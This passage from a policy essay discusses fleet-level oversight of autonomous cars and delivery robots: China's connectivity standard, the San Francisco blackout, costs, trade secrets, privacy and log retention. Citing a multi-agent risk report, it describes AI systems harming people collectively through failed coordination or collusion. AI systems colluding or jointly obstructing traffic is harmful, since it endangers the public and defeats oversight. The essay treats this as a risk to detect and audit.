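China's draft standard addresses the kind of connection failure suspected in Wuhan. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, the mandatory standard was ready for approval on 16 June 2026. It would require a car to respond safely using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance isn't working. Although the standard covers single cars, it would also make a fleet less likely to stop all at once, because fewer cars would depend on the same connection. It would help less if the cars were centrally ordered to stop, which is the other suspected cause in Wuhan.

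### The case for overseeing whole fleets, and the objections

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the broadest argument for fleet-level oversight. It argues that AI systems that are safe on their own can do harm together, through failed coordination, conflict or collusion, and that testing each system separately can miss this. The report covers AI in general, but the blackout in San Francisco is a good example. Waiting for advice at a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting for the same small staff can block a district.

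Common safety figures don't measure this risk. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still delay ambulances.

Cost is the most immediate objection. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that California's reports overlap with federal and local ones, and that even minor changes, such as new operating days, require a permit amendment. More reporting would be especially hard on small companies, because a firm with 20 robots, like the one in Seoul, can't spread the cost over thousands of vehicles.

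Some fleet-level oversight would need little new data. California's stoppage reports from commercial fleets already include times and coordinates, so the DMV could combine different companies' reports and look for stops that happened together. Auditors can also save money by sampling. If two companies coordinate on one day in 20, an auditor who examines 60 randomly chosen days has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one day with coordination, but would still need a test good enough to recognise it.

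Companies also object that the data would reveal trade secrets. Waymo gave this reason for withholding its number of stops after the blackout. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a company must supply a redacted version of its documents and justify each redaction. This is a sensible compromise that lets the regulator see more than the public, but independent researchers get only the redacted version, and the company is the first to decide what to remove.

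Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because an auditor who can follow every delivery also learns who receives them. Flight records contain destinations, and a camera network dense enough to track sidewalk robots would film everyone who walks past. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wants the public to know more about drone crashes, the drones' technical capabilities and data services that handle personal information. It also wants the FAA to require a privacy assessment before approving an operator. The demands for disclosure and privacy are compatible if regulators publish incidents but withhold customers' addresses from the public.

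If rival companies could read a database of each other's fleet movements, a system built to detect collusion would give them the kind of information that the airlines and landlords shared. Companies should therefore be able to send data to the auditor but not see each other's.

Constantly tracking every vehicle is hard to justify while there is no well-documented case of collusion between delivery fleets. Requiring companies to keep their logs and hand them over after a serious incident is easier to justify. The retention period would have to be long enough, because under a 45-day rule a company could delete the relevant data before a quarterly report reached the regulator.
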